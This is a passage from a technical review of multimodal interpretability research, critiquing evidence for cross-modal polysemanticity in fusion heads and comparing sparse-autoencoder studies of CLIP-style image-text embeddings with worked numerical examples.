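| MMVAE with distillation | 482 | 465 | 390 | 298 | 270 |
| MMVAE with EBR | 485 | 477 | 431 | 405 | 395 |
| GMC | 1877 | 1330 | 1146 | 930 | 872 |
| GMC with distillation | 1905 | 1676 | 1533 | 1427 | 1390 |
| GMC with EBR | 1912 | 1825 | 1709 | 1600 | 1588 |

An encoder trained on a single modality had a rank of 198 in the MMVAE experiment and 1255 in the GMC experiment. Both untreated fused models ended up with lower ranks. Chaudhuri and colleagues conclude that the models had to take the added features from polysemantic subspaces they had already learned, and that this bottleneck is the root cause of modality collapse.

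However, the bottleneck does not appear at β = 0, where the modality gets no extra weight and the theory predicts the worst collapse. There, models without EBR have ranks within 2% of those with it. The MMVAE representation has more than twice the rank of the single-modality encoder. Low rank appears only once the experimenters push the model to use the modality it had ignored.

Chaudhuri and colleagues also describe a sharp drop around a critical point in both models, resembling a phase transition. The MMVAE figures fit this description, falling from 398 to 110 between β = 4 and β = 6. The GMC figures don't, because their largest drop is the first, from 1877 to 1330, and the later drops are much smaller.

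Extra weight can lower a measured rank without changing which features share neurons. Suppose that ten directions at right angles all have a singular value of 1, with eight carrying notes and two carrying laboratory values. The effective rank is 10. Multiplying the laboratory values by 8 gives eight shares of 1/24 and two of 1/3, and the effective rank falls to 6. Every feature keeps its direction and stays as readable as before. Chaudhuri and colleagues specify neither their formula for rank nor how β enters the model, so it is hard to tell how much of the drop they report comes from weighting. A count of all nonzero singular values would stay at 10, but practical counts usually leave out values below a threshold that often depends on the largest singular value, so they can fall too.

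This could also explain why the rank falls below that of a single modality. As β grows, the ignored modality dominates the measurement, and its encoder inside the fused model may have learned fewer directions than an encoder trained alone. Distillation would then preserve the rank by training the weak encoder to match a richer representation, so that amplifying this encoder would strengthen many directions instead of a few.

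The rank of a fused representation depends on which modalities it combines. Kim and colleagues measured how much fusing colour video with another modality raised the effective rank of each. They scored each pairing by the harmonic mean of the two gains, 2Δ₁Δ₂/(Δ₁ + Δ₂), which is high only when both modalities gain. For example, two gains of 10 give a score of 10, while gains of 19 and 1 give 1.9. Depth video scored higher than text, motion-sensor readings or additional camera views. The other pairings tended to raise the rank of one modality but not the other, whose rank stayed the same or fell. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to how well the modalities complement each other.

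In addition to rank, Chaudhuri and colleagues measure how similar the fused representation is to the encodings of the strongest and weakest modalities. Under EBR, both encodings matched the fused representation more consistently, which they interpret as a sign that the model uses all its modalities. But both remedies train the modalities to resemble each other. If a laboratory encoder learns to produce the same output as the notes encoder, both outputs are equally similar to the fused representation, even if the fusion head gives the laboratory input zero weight.

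### Redundancy among coordinates

The variance inflation factor (VIF) measures how well the other coordinates of a representation predict one coordinate linearly:

VIFⱼ = 1/(1 − Rⱼ²)

Here Rⱼ² is the R² of the best linear prediction of coordinate j from the others. A coordinate unrelated to the others has a VIF of 1, and an exact linear combination of them has an infinite VIF. Chaudhuri and colleagues report averages over all coordinates:

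| Number of modalities | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 1.15 | 2.68 | 3.51 | 4.70 |
| With distillation | 1.09 | 1.90 | 2.30 | 2.68 |
| With EBR | 1.05 | 1.26 | 1.32 | 1.55 |

For a coordinate with the average variance inflation factor (VIF), the other coordinates would predict 13% of its variance in the untreated model with two modalities and 79% with five. With EBR and five modalities, they would predict 35%.

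Medical records are likely to contain such redundancy. For example, a diagnosis of diabetes and a prescription for insulin tend to occur in the same patients. Suppose one neuron responds only to the diagnosis and another only to the prescription, and their correlation is 0.8. Each has a VIF of 1/(1 − 0.64), or about 2.8, although neither is polysemantic. Adding modalities that describe the same illnesses should therefore raise the average VIF even in a head where every neuron has a single meaning.

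VIF can also miss polysemantic neurons. In the layer rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both the notes and the laboratory values. If the two features are independent and have the same variance, the neurons are uncorrelated, so each has the minimum VIF of 1.

Chaudhuri and colleagues connect redundancy to low rank by noting that linear redundancy in a regression corresponds to a matrix without full rank. But if a representation lacked full rank, at least one coordinate would be an exact linear combination of the others, and the average VIF would be infinite. The untreated representation has an average VIF of 4.70, so it has full rank, although its effective rank could still be low.

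The reduction in VIF under EBR is harder to dismiss, because making the modalities alike might be expected to create more redundancy. The reduction fits the claim that EBR helps the model encode features independently. It would also fit a simpler explanation, that the new encoders remove an irrelevant influence common to several modalities, such as the ward. Measuring VIF separately for pairs of coordinates with known meanings could distinguish the two explanations.

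### Guessing which modality a weight serves

In the most direct attempt to measure cross-modal polysemanticity, Chaudhuri and colleagues trained a two-layer ReLU network to classify the weights of single-modality models by modality. They then applied the classifier to the fusion heads of two-modality models and averaged its cross-entropy. They interpret a high average as uncertainty about which modality a neuron serves, and therefore as a sign that the modalities share neurons.

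For a single prediction, cross-entropy is −ln q, where q is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct answer. The averages correspond to these probabilities:

| Model | Average cross-entropy | Constant q with the same average |
|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 5.66 | 0.3% |
| With distillation | 2.09 | 12% |
| With EBR | 0.59 | 55% |

A classifier that is completely uncertain between two modalities gives each a probability of 50%, which produces a cross-entropy of ln 2, or about 0.69. The values of 5.66 and 2.09 are far higher, so they must partly reflect confident errors. For the untreated head, the classifier often gave nearly all the probability to the wrong modality, which is very different from being unable to decide because a neuron serves both.

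The value for EBR is also ambiguous. An average of 0.59 could mean that the classifier gave the correct modality a probability of about 55% for every neuron, which is close to guessing. It could also mean that the classifier was right and nearly certain about nine neurons in ten, but gave the correct modality a probability of only 0.3% for the tenth. Under Chaudhuri and colleagues' definition, the head would be almost entirely shared in the first case and almost entirely separated in the second.

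The correct answer for a neuron that receives both modalities is also unclear. Chaudhuri and colleagues presumably assigned each set of weights to one modality, though they do not explain how. With an even split as the target, the cross-entropy could not fall below 0.69, and EBR scored 0.59.

The confident errors may come from the change of setting. The classifier was trained on single-modality models, whose weights can differ from those of a fusion head in size and arrangement. Size alone can greatly change the cross-entropy. If the classifier's logit for the wrong modality is higher by 1, the cross-entropy is ln(1 + e), or 1.31. In a ReLU classifier without biases, multiplying all the fusion-head weights it receives as input by 5 raises this gap to 5 and the cross-entropy to 5.01, without changing the balance between the modalities. EBR and distillation might lower the cross-entropy by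 changing the scale of the weights.

In the first layer of a fusion head, how much a neuron mixes modalities can be measured directly, without a trained classifier. Each weight multiplies the output of a known encoder, so one can put the encoder outputs on a common scale, add up the neuron's squared weights for each modality, and compute the entropy of the resulting shares. With two modalities, a neuron with equal shares has an entropy of 0.69, and one with shares of 99% and 1% has an entropy of 0.06. This measure would not distinguish useful multimodal neurons from polysemantic ones.

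In *Compose and Fuse* (2025), a linear classifier used the attention patterns of multimodal language models to identify whether a fact came from text, an image or audio. It was perfectly accurate even after fusion, and the signal was strongest in the first four layers of the language model. This shows that the networks preserved the source of each fact, but not that they kept the features of different modalities separate. They could still have stored unrelated facts in the same neurons.

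### Robustness to added noise

Finally, Chaudhuri and colleagues cite the experiment described earlier, in which distillation and EBR limited the damage from adding 5% to 50% noise to the weakest modality. They argue by elimination that the harmful noise must come from interference between modalities in shared neurons, because the fusion head has no external source of noise and separating features reduces noise.

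The argument leaves out the encoders, which can pass noise to the fusion head whether or not any neurons are shared. Telling lost information from interference also requires a comparison with a model trained without the noisy modality. In the earlier one-neuron example, with h = a + k(b + ε), the best weight k is 1/(1 + σ²), where σ² is the variance of the noise. Raising σ² from 9 to 99 lowers k from 0.1 to 0.01 and raises the expected error from 0.90 to 0.99. The error approaches 1.0, the value for ignoring the laboratory values, but never exceeds it. Lost information alone would not explain a model doing worse than one trained without the noisy modality. The cause could be interference with the other modalities or overfitting to the noise. Chaudhuri and colleagues compared the treated and untreated models with each other, but not with a model that lacked the weakest modality.

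### Labels and ablations in related networks

Other researchers have examined individual neurons in networks that combine modalities, though mostly not in fusion heads. In *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models*, Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025) studied the 352,256 feed-forward neurons of LLaVA, which processes image patches and text in a shared transformer. They ran it on 23,000 images with descriptions and, for each neuron, selected the 50 inputs that activated it most. They counted an input as multimodal for a neuron if more than four image patches and more than two text tokens exceeded set activation thresholds.

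Many neurons responded mainly to images or mainly to text. Others responded to both, usually to the same concept, such as doughnuts in the picture and the word for them. These are multimodal neurons in the sense used here, but the method favours them because each text described its image, so a neuron with one concept could easily respond to both parts of the same input. A neuron that responded to pictures of zebras and to the word "siren" would usually respond to only one part at a time, so its 50 inputs would be a mix of visual and textual ones, with few multimodal ones. Finding such neurons requires pairing images with unrelated texts.

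In *Correct When Paired, Wrong When Split*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) went further and edited neurons. In InstructBLIP, another model that feeds images into a language model, they ranked neurons by how much each raised the output score of a word related to a fact. They then compared the top neurons for questions that named a person or object with those for questions that referred to it through an image. The overlap was only 0.018 for the top 50 neurons and 0.022 for the top 1,000. When a question contained an image, adding the name hardly changed the set, with an overlap of about 0.93.

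After earlier editing methods were applied, models often gave the corrected answer when a question included an image but the old answer when it was text-only. Fu and colleagues reduced this problem by editing the visual and textual neurons separately. Their results suggest that a shared layer can process the same fact with largely different neurons, depending on the input. The results do not show whether either set of neurons is also used for unrelated features of the other modality.

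The experiments closest to a test of a fusion head come from neuroscience. *Normative and neural network models of multisensory integration* (Ghosh and Butler, 2026) reviews small feedforward networks in which two senses feed one hidden layer, much as two encoders feed a fusion head. Researchers label the hidden neurons by their responses and then switch off groups. For example, Rideaux and colleagues distinguished congruent neurons, which prefer the same direction of movement in both senses, from opposite neurons, which prefer opposite directions. Both types helped the network infer whether two signals had a common cause.

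An opposite neuron might respond to rightward movement in vision and leftward movement in the sense of balance. This mismatch is useful information, although the neuron looks like it has two mismatched features when each sense is measured separately. Other ablations in the review showed that the importance of a neuron type depends on the task. Neurons that respond to two signals with about the sum of their separate responses mattered in different conditions from neurons with a larger combined response. A test for harmful sharing therefore has to measure what a neuron contributes as well as what activates it.

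### A test with known features

Shi and colleagues separate six levels of claim about a feature, from weakest to strongest: it is present in the activations, a given kind of decoder can read it, it is identified as a particular direction, a reconstruction can replace it while preserving the network's behaviour, it causes behaviour, or it is part of an explanation that predicts new behaviour. None of the five measurements above establishes even the first level for any named feature. To establish harmful sharing, experimenters must both identify feature directions and intervene on them, which is easiest when they choose the features themselves.

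Part of the method already exists in *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?*, where Vaithinathan Aravindan, Jha and Kulkarni (2025) created 500 images of simple objects from 16 known features: five shapes, six colours and five positions. For each of 24,576 units in CLIP's image encoder, they took the 30 images that activated it most and counted how often each feature occurred. One unit responded to circles, squares and the colour pink. CLIP's output was more likely to confuse pairs of features that scored higher for sharing units, but the correlation was weak.

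Their score would need to change for a fusion head because it measures how strongly the units represent two features, not whether the features share units. For each unit, it adds the affinities of the two features, where an affinity is a feature's share of all the occurrences counted. If one unit responds only to circles and another only to red, the total is 1 + 1 = 2. If both units respond equally to circles and red, the total is again 2. Multiplying the two affinities for each unit, then adding the products, gives 0 in the first case and 0.5 in the second. The units are also outputs without an activation function, so they are not neurons in the strict sense used by Elhage and colleagues.

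A direct test could use the small fusion head proposed earlier, in five steps:

1. Generate two input streams with known features, some predictive of the label and some noisy. Control how often features from different streams occur together, and include pairs with unrelated meanings.
2. Train a fusion head on both streams, and repeat this with many random starting weights. Ghosh and Butler recommend reporting how often a result occurs, because networks with different starting weights can learn different solutions.
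3. Switch each feature on and off while keeping the rest of the input fixed, and record the average change in every neuron. The changes give an estimated direction for each feature and reveal which neurons it shares with features of the other stream.
4. Remove the noisy features of one stream from the input and measure how well a decoder reads the predictive features of both streams.
5. As a control, remove noisy features of equal strength that share few neurons with those predictive features.

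The result of step 4 depends on whether the decoder stays fixed. Suppose home oxygen (a) and potassium (b), the features with overlapping directions in the earlier example, are independent with variance 1. The fixed readout a + 0.6b has an R² of 0.64 for oxygen, and removing potassium raises this to 1. But a newly fitted decoder can cancel the potassium, so its R² is already 1 before the removal. The improvement with the fixed decoder would therefore reveal interference that later layers could correct. If a single neuron instead receives oxygen plus independent noise of variance 9, even the best linear decoder has an R² of only 0.1 until the noise is removed. An improvement that persists with a newly fitted decoder is therefore stronger evidence that the layer lacks room.

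The test could also show which modality's signal the noisy laboratory features mask. If they mask the laboratory signal, as the paper proposes, removing them should mainly improve the readout of the predictive laboratory features. If they mask the notes, as the talk suggests, removing them should mainly improve the readout of the notes. Either improvement should be larger than in the control. To connect the interference to modality collapse, the experimenter could continue training without the shared noise and check whether shuffling the laboratory values between patients changes the predictions more than before.

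Such heads could also be used to calibrate the existing measurements. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) takes this approach, checking measures of superposition against single-input toy models whose features and weights are known. For fusion, one could compute rank, VIF and the classifier's cross-entropy in heads with known amounts of cross-modal sharing. If adding modalities raised VIF just as much in heads where each modality has its own neurons, the rise from 1.15 to 4.70 would be evidence of overlapping records rather than shared neurons.

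## What do neurons and sparse autoencoders show in joint image-text spaces?

Neurons in CLIP can represent one concept in several forms, such as a photograph, a drawing and a written word. The directions that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) find in image-text models can do the same. Researchers disagree about how often the same direction represents a concept in both images and text, partly because an SAE can decompose one set of embeddings in several ways. Evidence from joint embedding spaces applies only indirectly to fusion heads. Studies of transformers that process image and text tokens in the same layers are more directly relevant.

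### Multimodal and polysemantic neurons in CLIP

*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) examined the image encoders of several CLIP models. One neuron responded to photographs of Spider-Man, drawings of him and pictures of the word "spider". Another responded to the colour yellow and the written words "yellow", "banana" and "lemon". By contrast, a neuron in an earlier image classifier that detected faces in photographs hardly responded to drawn faces or text.

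All these inputs, including the words, reached the neurons as pixels, so the neurons are multimodal only in a loose sense.

Goh and colleagues also classified a sample of 50 neurons from the encoder's last convolutional layer. They judged 76% interpretable and 18% polysemantic, with several facets that each made sense. They could not yet interpret the other 6%. The sample is small, so the true share of polysemantic neurons could be from about 7% to 29%.

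A multimodal neuron and a polysemantic one can look alike in a list of the inputs that activate them most, because both lists contain dissimilar items. Weaker activations help tell them apart. Goh and colleagues studied a neuron that responded most strongly to Donald Trump, labelling about 650 images that activated it to different degrees. Over 90% of the images with activations more than 30 standard deviations above zero were related to Trump. The neuron responded more weakly to people who had worked with him, such as Mike Pence. This pattern suggests one concept and its associations, whereas a second, unrelated peak would have suggested polysemanticity. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* describes a similar problem with SAEs: a unit named after the Golden Gate Bridge because of its strongest activations is active mostly on text unrelated to the bridge.

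A neuron's effect on the output provides further evidence. OpenAI describes a neuron in CLIP that responds both to piggy banks and to the string "$$$". Activating this neuron with dollar signs made CLIP classify a dog as a piggy bank. The symbols affected the output in the same way as the object, as one would expect if the neuron represents a single concept, money. If a neuron instead responded to both zebras and sirens, activating it alone would tend to make both labels more likely, and distinguishing them would require other neurons.

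The boundary between one concept and several is not sharp. One neuron for morning also responded to pictures of breakfast, a distinct but related concept. For the theory of modality collapse, whether this neuron counts as polysemantic matters less than whether the task requires the network to distinguish the two concepts.

Studying single neurons also leaves much of a representation unexplained. CLIP could often recognise that a photograph was from San Francisco, but OpenAI found no neuron for the city. OpenAI suggested that the information might lie along a direction across many neurons, or in some more complex structure. SAEs are a way to search for such directions.

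### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE rewrites an activation vector x as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Its units, or latents, are candidates for the features of the network. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used the following version:

zᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ·x + bᵢ)

x̂ = c + Σᵢ zᵢdᵢ

The encoder direction eᵢ and the bias bᵢ determine how active latent i is. The decoder multiplies each latent's direction dᵢ by its activity zᵢ, adds up the results and adds a constant vector c. Training minimises

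|x − x̂|² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ|dᵢ|

averaged over many activation vectors. The first term penalises reconstruction errors. The second penalises total activity, so that only a few latents are active on each input.

This can recover features because the penalty favours a latent that points along the feature. In the earlier layer, home oxygen lies along (1, 0) and potassium along (0.6, 0.8). When only potassium is present, a latent along (0.6, 0.8) reproduces the vector with an activity of 1. Latents along the two axes would need activities of 0.6 and 0.8, a total of 1.4, and would therefore incur a larger penalty.

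The same penalty can also lead an SAE to merge two features that the network represents separately, simply because they occur together. If oxygen and potassium always occurred together, each with a value of 1, two separate latents would have a total activity of 2. A single latent along their sum, (1.6, 0.8), would have an activity of only 1.79.

Many newer SAEs replace the activity penalty with a fixed limit. A TopK SAE keeps the k most active latents for each input and sets the rest to zero. A BatchTopK SAE applies the limit to a whole batch, so some inputs can use more than k latents and others fewer.

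Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic language model that also accepts images. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. About 65% of the latents in the largest SAE were never active in a sample of ten million tokens.

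The researchers trained these SAEs only on text, but the latent for the Golden Gate Bridge was also active on pictures of it, and other latents responded to relevant images too. This match could not have come from fitting the SAEs to images and text together, so it is good evidence that Claude itself represented some concepts along overlapping directions in both modalities.

This finding concerns multimodal features. A latent that also responded to images of something unrelated would be evidence of cross-modal polysemanticity, though that response could instead reflect interference in the SAE's readout. A dictionary learned from text also has no latents dedicated to features that occur only in images.

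### Latents that are active for one modality

To study how joint embedding spaces represent both modalities, Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, trained BatchTopK SAEs on image and text embeddings together. They used four models (CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP2 and AIMv2) and 600,000 embeddings per model from COCO, a dataset of captioned photographs. For each latent, they computed a modality score:

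modality scoreᵢ = E_image(zᵢ) / (E_image(zᵢ) + E_text(zᵢ))

Here E_image(zᵢ) is the latent's average activity on images and E_text(zᵢ) is its average activity on text. A score of 1 means the latent is active only on images, 0 means it is active only on text, and 0.5 means it is equally active on both.

In all four models, most scores were close to 0 or 1. Weighting each latent by its average activity, which Papadimitriou and colleagues call its energy, made the split even clearer, because almost all the energy belonged to latents that were active on only one modality.

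But such a latent does not necessarily represent modality. Papadimitriou and colleagues also used each latent's direction to classify embeddings as images or text, and many directions did little better than guessing, especially in CLIP and AIMv2. They attribute the contrast between the latents' activity and their directions to the step that keeps only the most active latents. Suppose that, before this step, a latent for dogs has a value of 0.50 on pictures of dogs and 0.44 on captions about dogs. If the cut-off is 0.45, the latent is active only on the pictures and has a modality score of 1, even though the two values are similar. Some of the observed split between modalities could therefore be an artefact of the SAE.

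If most latents serve a single modality, something must still connect pictures with their captions. Papadimitriou and colleagues measure this connection with a bridge score for each pair of latents:

bridgeᵢⱼ = E(zᵢ^image zⱼ^text) × (dᵢ·dⱼ)

The first factor is the average product of latent i's activity on an image and latent j's activity on the matching caption. The second factor measures how closely their directions agree. Suppose an image latent for surfboards and a text latent for surfing both have an activity of 1 in the same 2% of pairs, and are not active together in any others. The bridge score is 0.01 if their directions have an inner product of 0.5, and 0 if the directions are at right angles. In practice, the surfboard latent had bridges to a cluster of related descriptions.

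In an SAE without a constant vector, the bridge scores of all pairs of latents add up to the average inner product between the reconstructed embeddings of an image and its caption. Each score is therefore one latent pair's contribution to the similarity that CLIP's training increases for matching images and captions. Training also makes mismatched images and captions less similar, but the scores don't measure this. An image latent and a text latent that were active on every input could have a high bridge score without helping to identify the right caption.

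The dictionaries also varied between training runs. Papadimitriou and colleagues trained five SAEs with 4,096 latents each on the same SigLIP2 embeddings, matched the most similar latents across runs and averaged the similarity of their directions. The average was only 0.16 for all 4,096 latents but 0.92 for the 512 with the most energy, which accounted for about 99% of the total energy. So the main latents for concepts such as "red" or "two women" are reproducible, but those for rare concepts such as "yaks" often are not.

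SAEs are limited as a tool for studying superposition because they recover rare features least reliably, and those features are the most likely to share dimensions in the toy models.

### Do ordinary SAEs miss shared concepts?

Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision–Language Embeddings*, argue that the split into image and text latents partly reflects a failure of ordinary SAEs. Their Iso-Energy Assumption is that a concept shared by images and text should have the same average squared activity in both. To favour shared concepts, they train an "aligned" SAE whose loss includes a small reward for similar latent activities on an image and its caption.

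They tested the idea on synthetic embeddings with known directions. They measured matching accuracy as the average cosine similarity between the activity of each true concept and that of its best-matching latent. When shared concepts had practically the same direction in both modalities, the standard SAE scored 0.29 and the aligned one 0.52. When the directions differed between modalities, the two scored about the same, with 0.83 for the standard SAE and 0.81 for the aligned one. The reward for alignment thus helped when concepts were truly shared and did not seem to create false ones.

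But the "standard" SAE in this test was a less common type that uses matching pursuit. It selects latents one at a time and subtracts each one's contribution before selecting the next, which makes it easier for near-duplicates to enter the dictionary. The synthetic test did not include the BatchTopK SAEs that Papadimitriou and colleagues used, so it cannot show that those SAEs miss shared concepts.

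Dhimoïla and colleagues measured which latents connect the two modalities in real embeddings. They called a latent bimodal if its modality score was between 0.05 and 0.95, and unimodal otherwise. They then divided the total bridge score of pairs with at least one bimodal latent by the total for pairs of unimodal latents. For CLIP, this ratio was 0.33 with the standard SAE and 4.23 with the aligned one.

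A ratio above 1 is less informative than it seems, because the numerator includes pairs in which only one latent is bimodal. If 56% of latents were bimodal and every pair had the same bridge score, 81% of pairs would include a bimodal latent, and the ratio would be about 4.2. In a better test, Dhimoïla and colleagues removed the unimodal latents and measured how often the reconstructed embeddings still matched images to their captions in batches of 256 image-caption pairs.

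With the aligned SAE, accuracy fell by 12.5 percentage points for CLIP and by at most 2.1 points for the other five models. This supports their view that shared latents carry most of the alignment, although CLIP is a notable exception. But the standard SAE also lost at most 3.9 points on the other five models. The advantage of alignment was therefore large only for CLIP, where it also depended on what the aligned SAE was compared with:

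| SAE trained on CLIP | Bridge ratio, small dictionary | Points lost, small dictionary | Bridge ratio, large dictionary | Points lost, large dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.46 | 13.4 | 1.71 | −2.4 |
| JumpReLU | 0.96 | 6 | 1.41 | 2.8 |
| TopK | 1.98 | 5 | 1.77 | 2.4 |
| BatchTopK | 0.97 | 5 | 2.71 | 8.9 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.33 | 22 | 1.13 | 13 |
| Aligned matching pursuit | 4.23 | 12 | 2.69 | 5.2 |

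The small dictionary has eight latents per embedding dimension, with about 20 active at a time, and the large one has 64 per dimension, with about 50 active. With the small dictionary, ordinary TopK and BatchTopK SAEs lost less than half as much accuracy as the aligned SAE. With the large one, ReLU, JumpReLU (a ReLU with a learned activation threshold) and TopK all did better than the aligned SAE, and the bridge ratio for BatchTopK was slightly higher. Matching pursuit seems to be at least as much of a problem as the lack of alignment.

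Part of the conflict with Papadimitriou and colleagues also comes from definitions. Dhimoïla and colleagues count a latent with 94% of its energy from images as bimodal, but it would be near the image-only end of the earlier study's histograms. The two groups also compute energy differently. If a latent is active equally often on images and text but five times as strongly on images, its modality score is 0.83 using average activity and 0.96 using average squared activity. Dhimoïla and colleagues report that the exact threshold made little difference, because most of their scores were close to 0, 0.5 or 1.

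The Iso-Energy Assumption can fail even for a concept that both modalities share. Suppose the sky appears in 30% of pictures but only 3% of captions mention it. Even if the model represents the sky along the same direction and with the same strength in both modalities, its modality score is 0.3/0.33, or 0.91. The imbalance then comes from what people write in captions, not from how the model represents the sky.

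### One concept, two directions

An SAE can use a single latent for a shared concept without loss only if the concept has the same direction in images and text. *Same Concept, Different Directions*, by Lee, Kwon and colleagues, presents evidence that the directions often differ. They trained one SAE on image embeddings and another on text embeddings. For each of 65 object categories in COCO, they selected the image latent that best distinguished pictures with the object from pictures without it, then selected a text latent in the same way using captions. The mean cosine distance between the two directions was 0.511, which corresponds to an angle of about 61 degrees.

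Errors in the SAEs could account for some of this distance. As a control, Lee and colleagues trained two SAEs per modality with different random seeds and compared latents whose activities were strongly correlated. The mean distance was about 0.17 within a modality and 0.56 between modalities. It fell to 0.27 for image-text pairs in which both latents were among the 5% most stable, so less reliable latents seem to inflate the average. Alternatively, the stable latents may represent common concepts, which CLIP's training may align more closely because they contribute more to the similarity of matching pairs. Either way, 0.511 probably overestimates the distance for the best-established concepts, although their image and text directions still differ.

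A simple example shows what this means for an SAE. Suppose the concept "sky" has the direction (0.87, 0.5) in images and (0.87, −0.5) in text. The two directions are 60 degrees apart, with an inner product of 0.5. At least three dictionaries can describe them:

| Latent directions | Active latents per input | Total activity | Squared error | Modality scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.87, 0.5) and (0.87, −0.5) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 and 0 |
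| (1, 0) | 1 | 0.87 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) | 2 | 1.37 | 0 | 0.5, 1 and 0 |

The dictionary with one latent per modality reconstructs the embeddings exactly with only one active latent per input. An SAE trained only to reconstruct the embeddings with few active latents therefore tends to find this solution, which splits the concept by modality. The single shared latent loses the part of each vector that distinguishes images from text, which is a quarter of the vector's squared length. The last dictionary keeps this part in two extra latents, but more latents are active per input.

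Lee and colleagues prove general versions of the first two cases for very sparse concepts and an SAE that activates one latent at a time. If the dictionary has at least two latents per concept, the loss is lowest when each concept has one latent for images and one for text. With fewer latents, some directions have to share a latent. For two unit directions with inner product ρ, the best shared latent leaves a squared error of (1 − ρ)/2 for each.

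Directions closest in angle tend to share a latent, whatever they mean. We can add a direction for clouds in images, 30 degrees from the image direction for sky and 90 degrees from the text direction for sky, and allow only two latents. Merging the two image directions gives a squared error of about 0.07 for each, compared with 0.25 for merging the image and text directions for sky. The SAE would therefore merge the image directions for sky and clouds and keep a separate latent for the word "sky". If the direction closest to the image direction for sky were instead that of an unrelated word, the merged latent would look cross-modally polysemantic even though the embeddings represent the two concepts along distinct directions.

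A reward for alignment can also make two directions share a latent. In the version that Lee and colleagues analyse, this happens once the reward's strength exceeds 2(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ), or about 0.67 for the sky example. They conclude that such rewards improve alignment but worsen reconstruction. The exact threshold does not carry over to the version used by Dhimoïla and colleagues, which rescales the activities on each input to a fixed length instead of using the raw activities.

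### Where the three studies conflict

The example also helps explain the dispute over which latents carry the alignment. The image and text vectors for "sky" have an inner product of 0.5 under every exact description. In the dictionary with one latent per modality, the whole product comes from a bridge between the two unimodal latents, as in the account of Papadimitriou and colleagues. In the dictionary with three latents, the shared latent contributes 0.75 and the two unimodal latents contribute −0.25. Removing the unimodal latents from this dictionary improves the match, which resembles what Dhimoïla and colleagues found in some models, but removing them from the first dictionary would leave nothing. The result of a removal test therefore depends on the SAE as well as the embeddings.

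Which description is better depends on what the concepts have in common. Suppose 1,000 concepts all differ between images and text by the same offset. A dictionary could then represent them exactly with 1,000 shared latents, plus one for images and one for text, instead of 2,000 separate ones. An input with 20 active concepts would need 21 active latents instead of 20. If every concept had its own offset, the shared description would need 3,000 latents and lose its advantage.

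There is evidence both for a constant offset between modalities and for offsets that vary by concept. Dhimoïla and colleagues found a few unimodal latents with very high energy and nearly parallel directions, only one of which was active at a time. They interpret these as small variations on a constant bias for each modality, which would help explain why Papadimitriou and colleagues found almost all the energy in unimodal latents. The separate SAEs of Lee and colleagues had bias terms that could absorb a constant offset, so the remaining distances suggest that many concepts also have their own offsets between image and text. A direct test would be to subtract the text direction from the image direction for each of the 65 categories and check how close to parallel the differences are.

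The studies also seem to disagree about whether the aligned SAE works. Lee and colleagues added its reward to a TopK SAE and used the SAE's latent activities on CLIP embeddings to find captions for COCO images. The top caption was correct for 4.7% of images, compared with 6.1% for an ordinary shared SAE, a difference within the variation between runs. Their own method, which trains separate SAEs and then pairs image and text latents whose activities correlate, reached 16.0%.

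These figures are consistent with the removal test because the two groups compared different things. Dhimoïla and colleagues compared reconstructed embeddings, in which latents with similar directions make an image and a caption similar. Lee and colleagues compared lists of latent activities, in which two different latents count as unrelated even if their directions are nearly the same. In the sky example, the embeddings have a similarity of 0.5, but the lists have a similarity of 0 when each modality has its own latent.

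The 65 categories measure sharing more directly. In the ordinary shared SAE, the same latent was the best detector of an object in both pictures and captions for 16 categories, compared with 18 when alignment was rewarded. Pairing the latents of separate SAEs matched the best detectors in 29 categories. Even this method may be too strict, since it pairs each image latent with only one text latent. When Lee and colleagues allowed the alignment to mix latents, the share of correct captions rose from 18.7% to 25.5% in a single run. This fits Papadimitriou and colleagues' finding that one visual concept often has bridges to several textual ones.

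The best-supported conclusion is that image and text embeddings contain related directions for many concepts. How many of these concepts count as shared depends on the type and size of the SAE, the modality-score threshold and the similarity measure.

### Why this is not a test of a fusion head

Each embedding in these studies encodes a single input, either an image or a text. An image feature and an unrelated text feature can therefore share a direction without ever being active in the same vector, so they cannot interfere within an embedding. Sharing a direction can still cause errors, because the embedding of a picture of one thing may resemble that of a caption about another. The theory of modality collapse requires noise from one modality to mask features of the other in a fusion head, but here a caption cannot add noise to a picture's embedding.

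The modality score would also need a new definition there. Each fused vector in the hospital model depends on both the notes and the laboratory values, so no set of vectors comes from the notes alone. A researcher could instead replace one patient's laboratory values with another's, keep the notes the same and record how much each latent changes, then replace the notes and keep the laboratory values the same. A latent that changed in both cases could be either a multimodal or a cross-modally polysemantic feature, and the checks for CLIP neurons could help tell which.

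Co-occurrence would be a bigger problem than in CLIP. An SAE can merge features that usually occur together, so it might combine a diagnosis in the notes with the matching laboratory result even if the fusion head represented them separately. Studying the head with mismatched notes and laboratory values would reduce this risk, although the head might behave differently on such unusual inputs.

### Image and text tokens in the same layers

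When image patches and text tokens pass through the same transformer weights, an SAE can use one dictionary for both. Liao, Yang and Wei (2026), in *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, did this for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model that feeds the output of a vision encoder into a language model. They used a monosemanticity score to measure how consistent the inputs that activated each latent were. At layer 15, an ordinary SAE scored 0.492 for images and 0.869 for text. The latents thus appeared much more mixed for images, although the image and text scores may not be directly comparable.

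One latent for a park bench, for example, was also active on the grass around it. This could mean that the model mixes the two, that the SAE does, or that the latent represents something like a park scene. Liao and colleagues attribute this to the SAE, which treats each patch as a separate token and does not account for which patches belong to the same object.

Their remedy groups the patches of an image into regions, using their positions and the attention between them, and adds two penalties to the training of the SAE:

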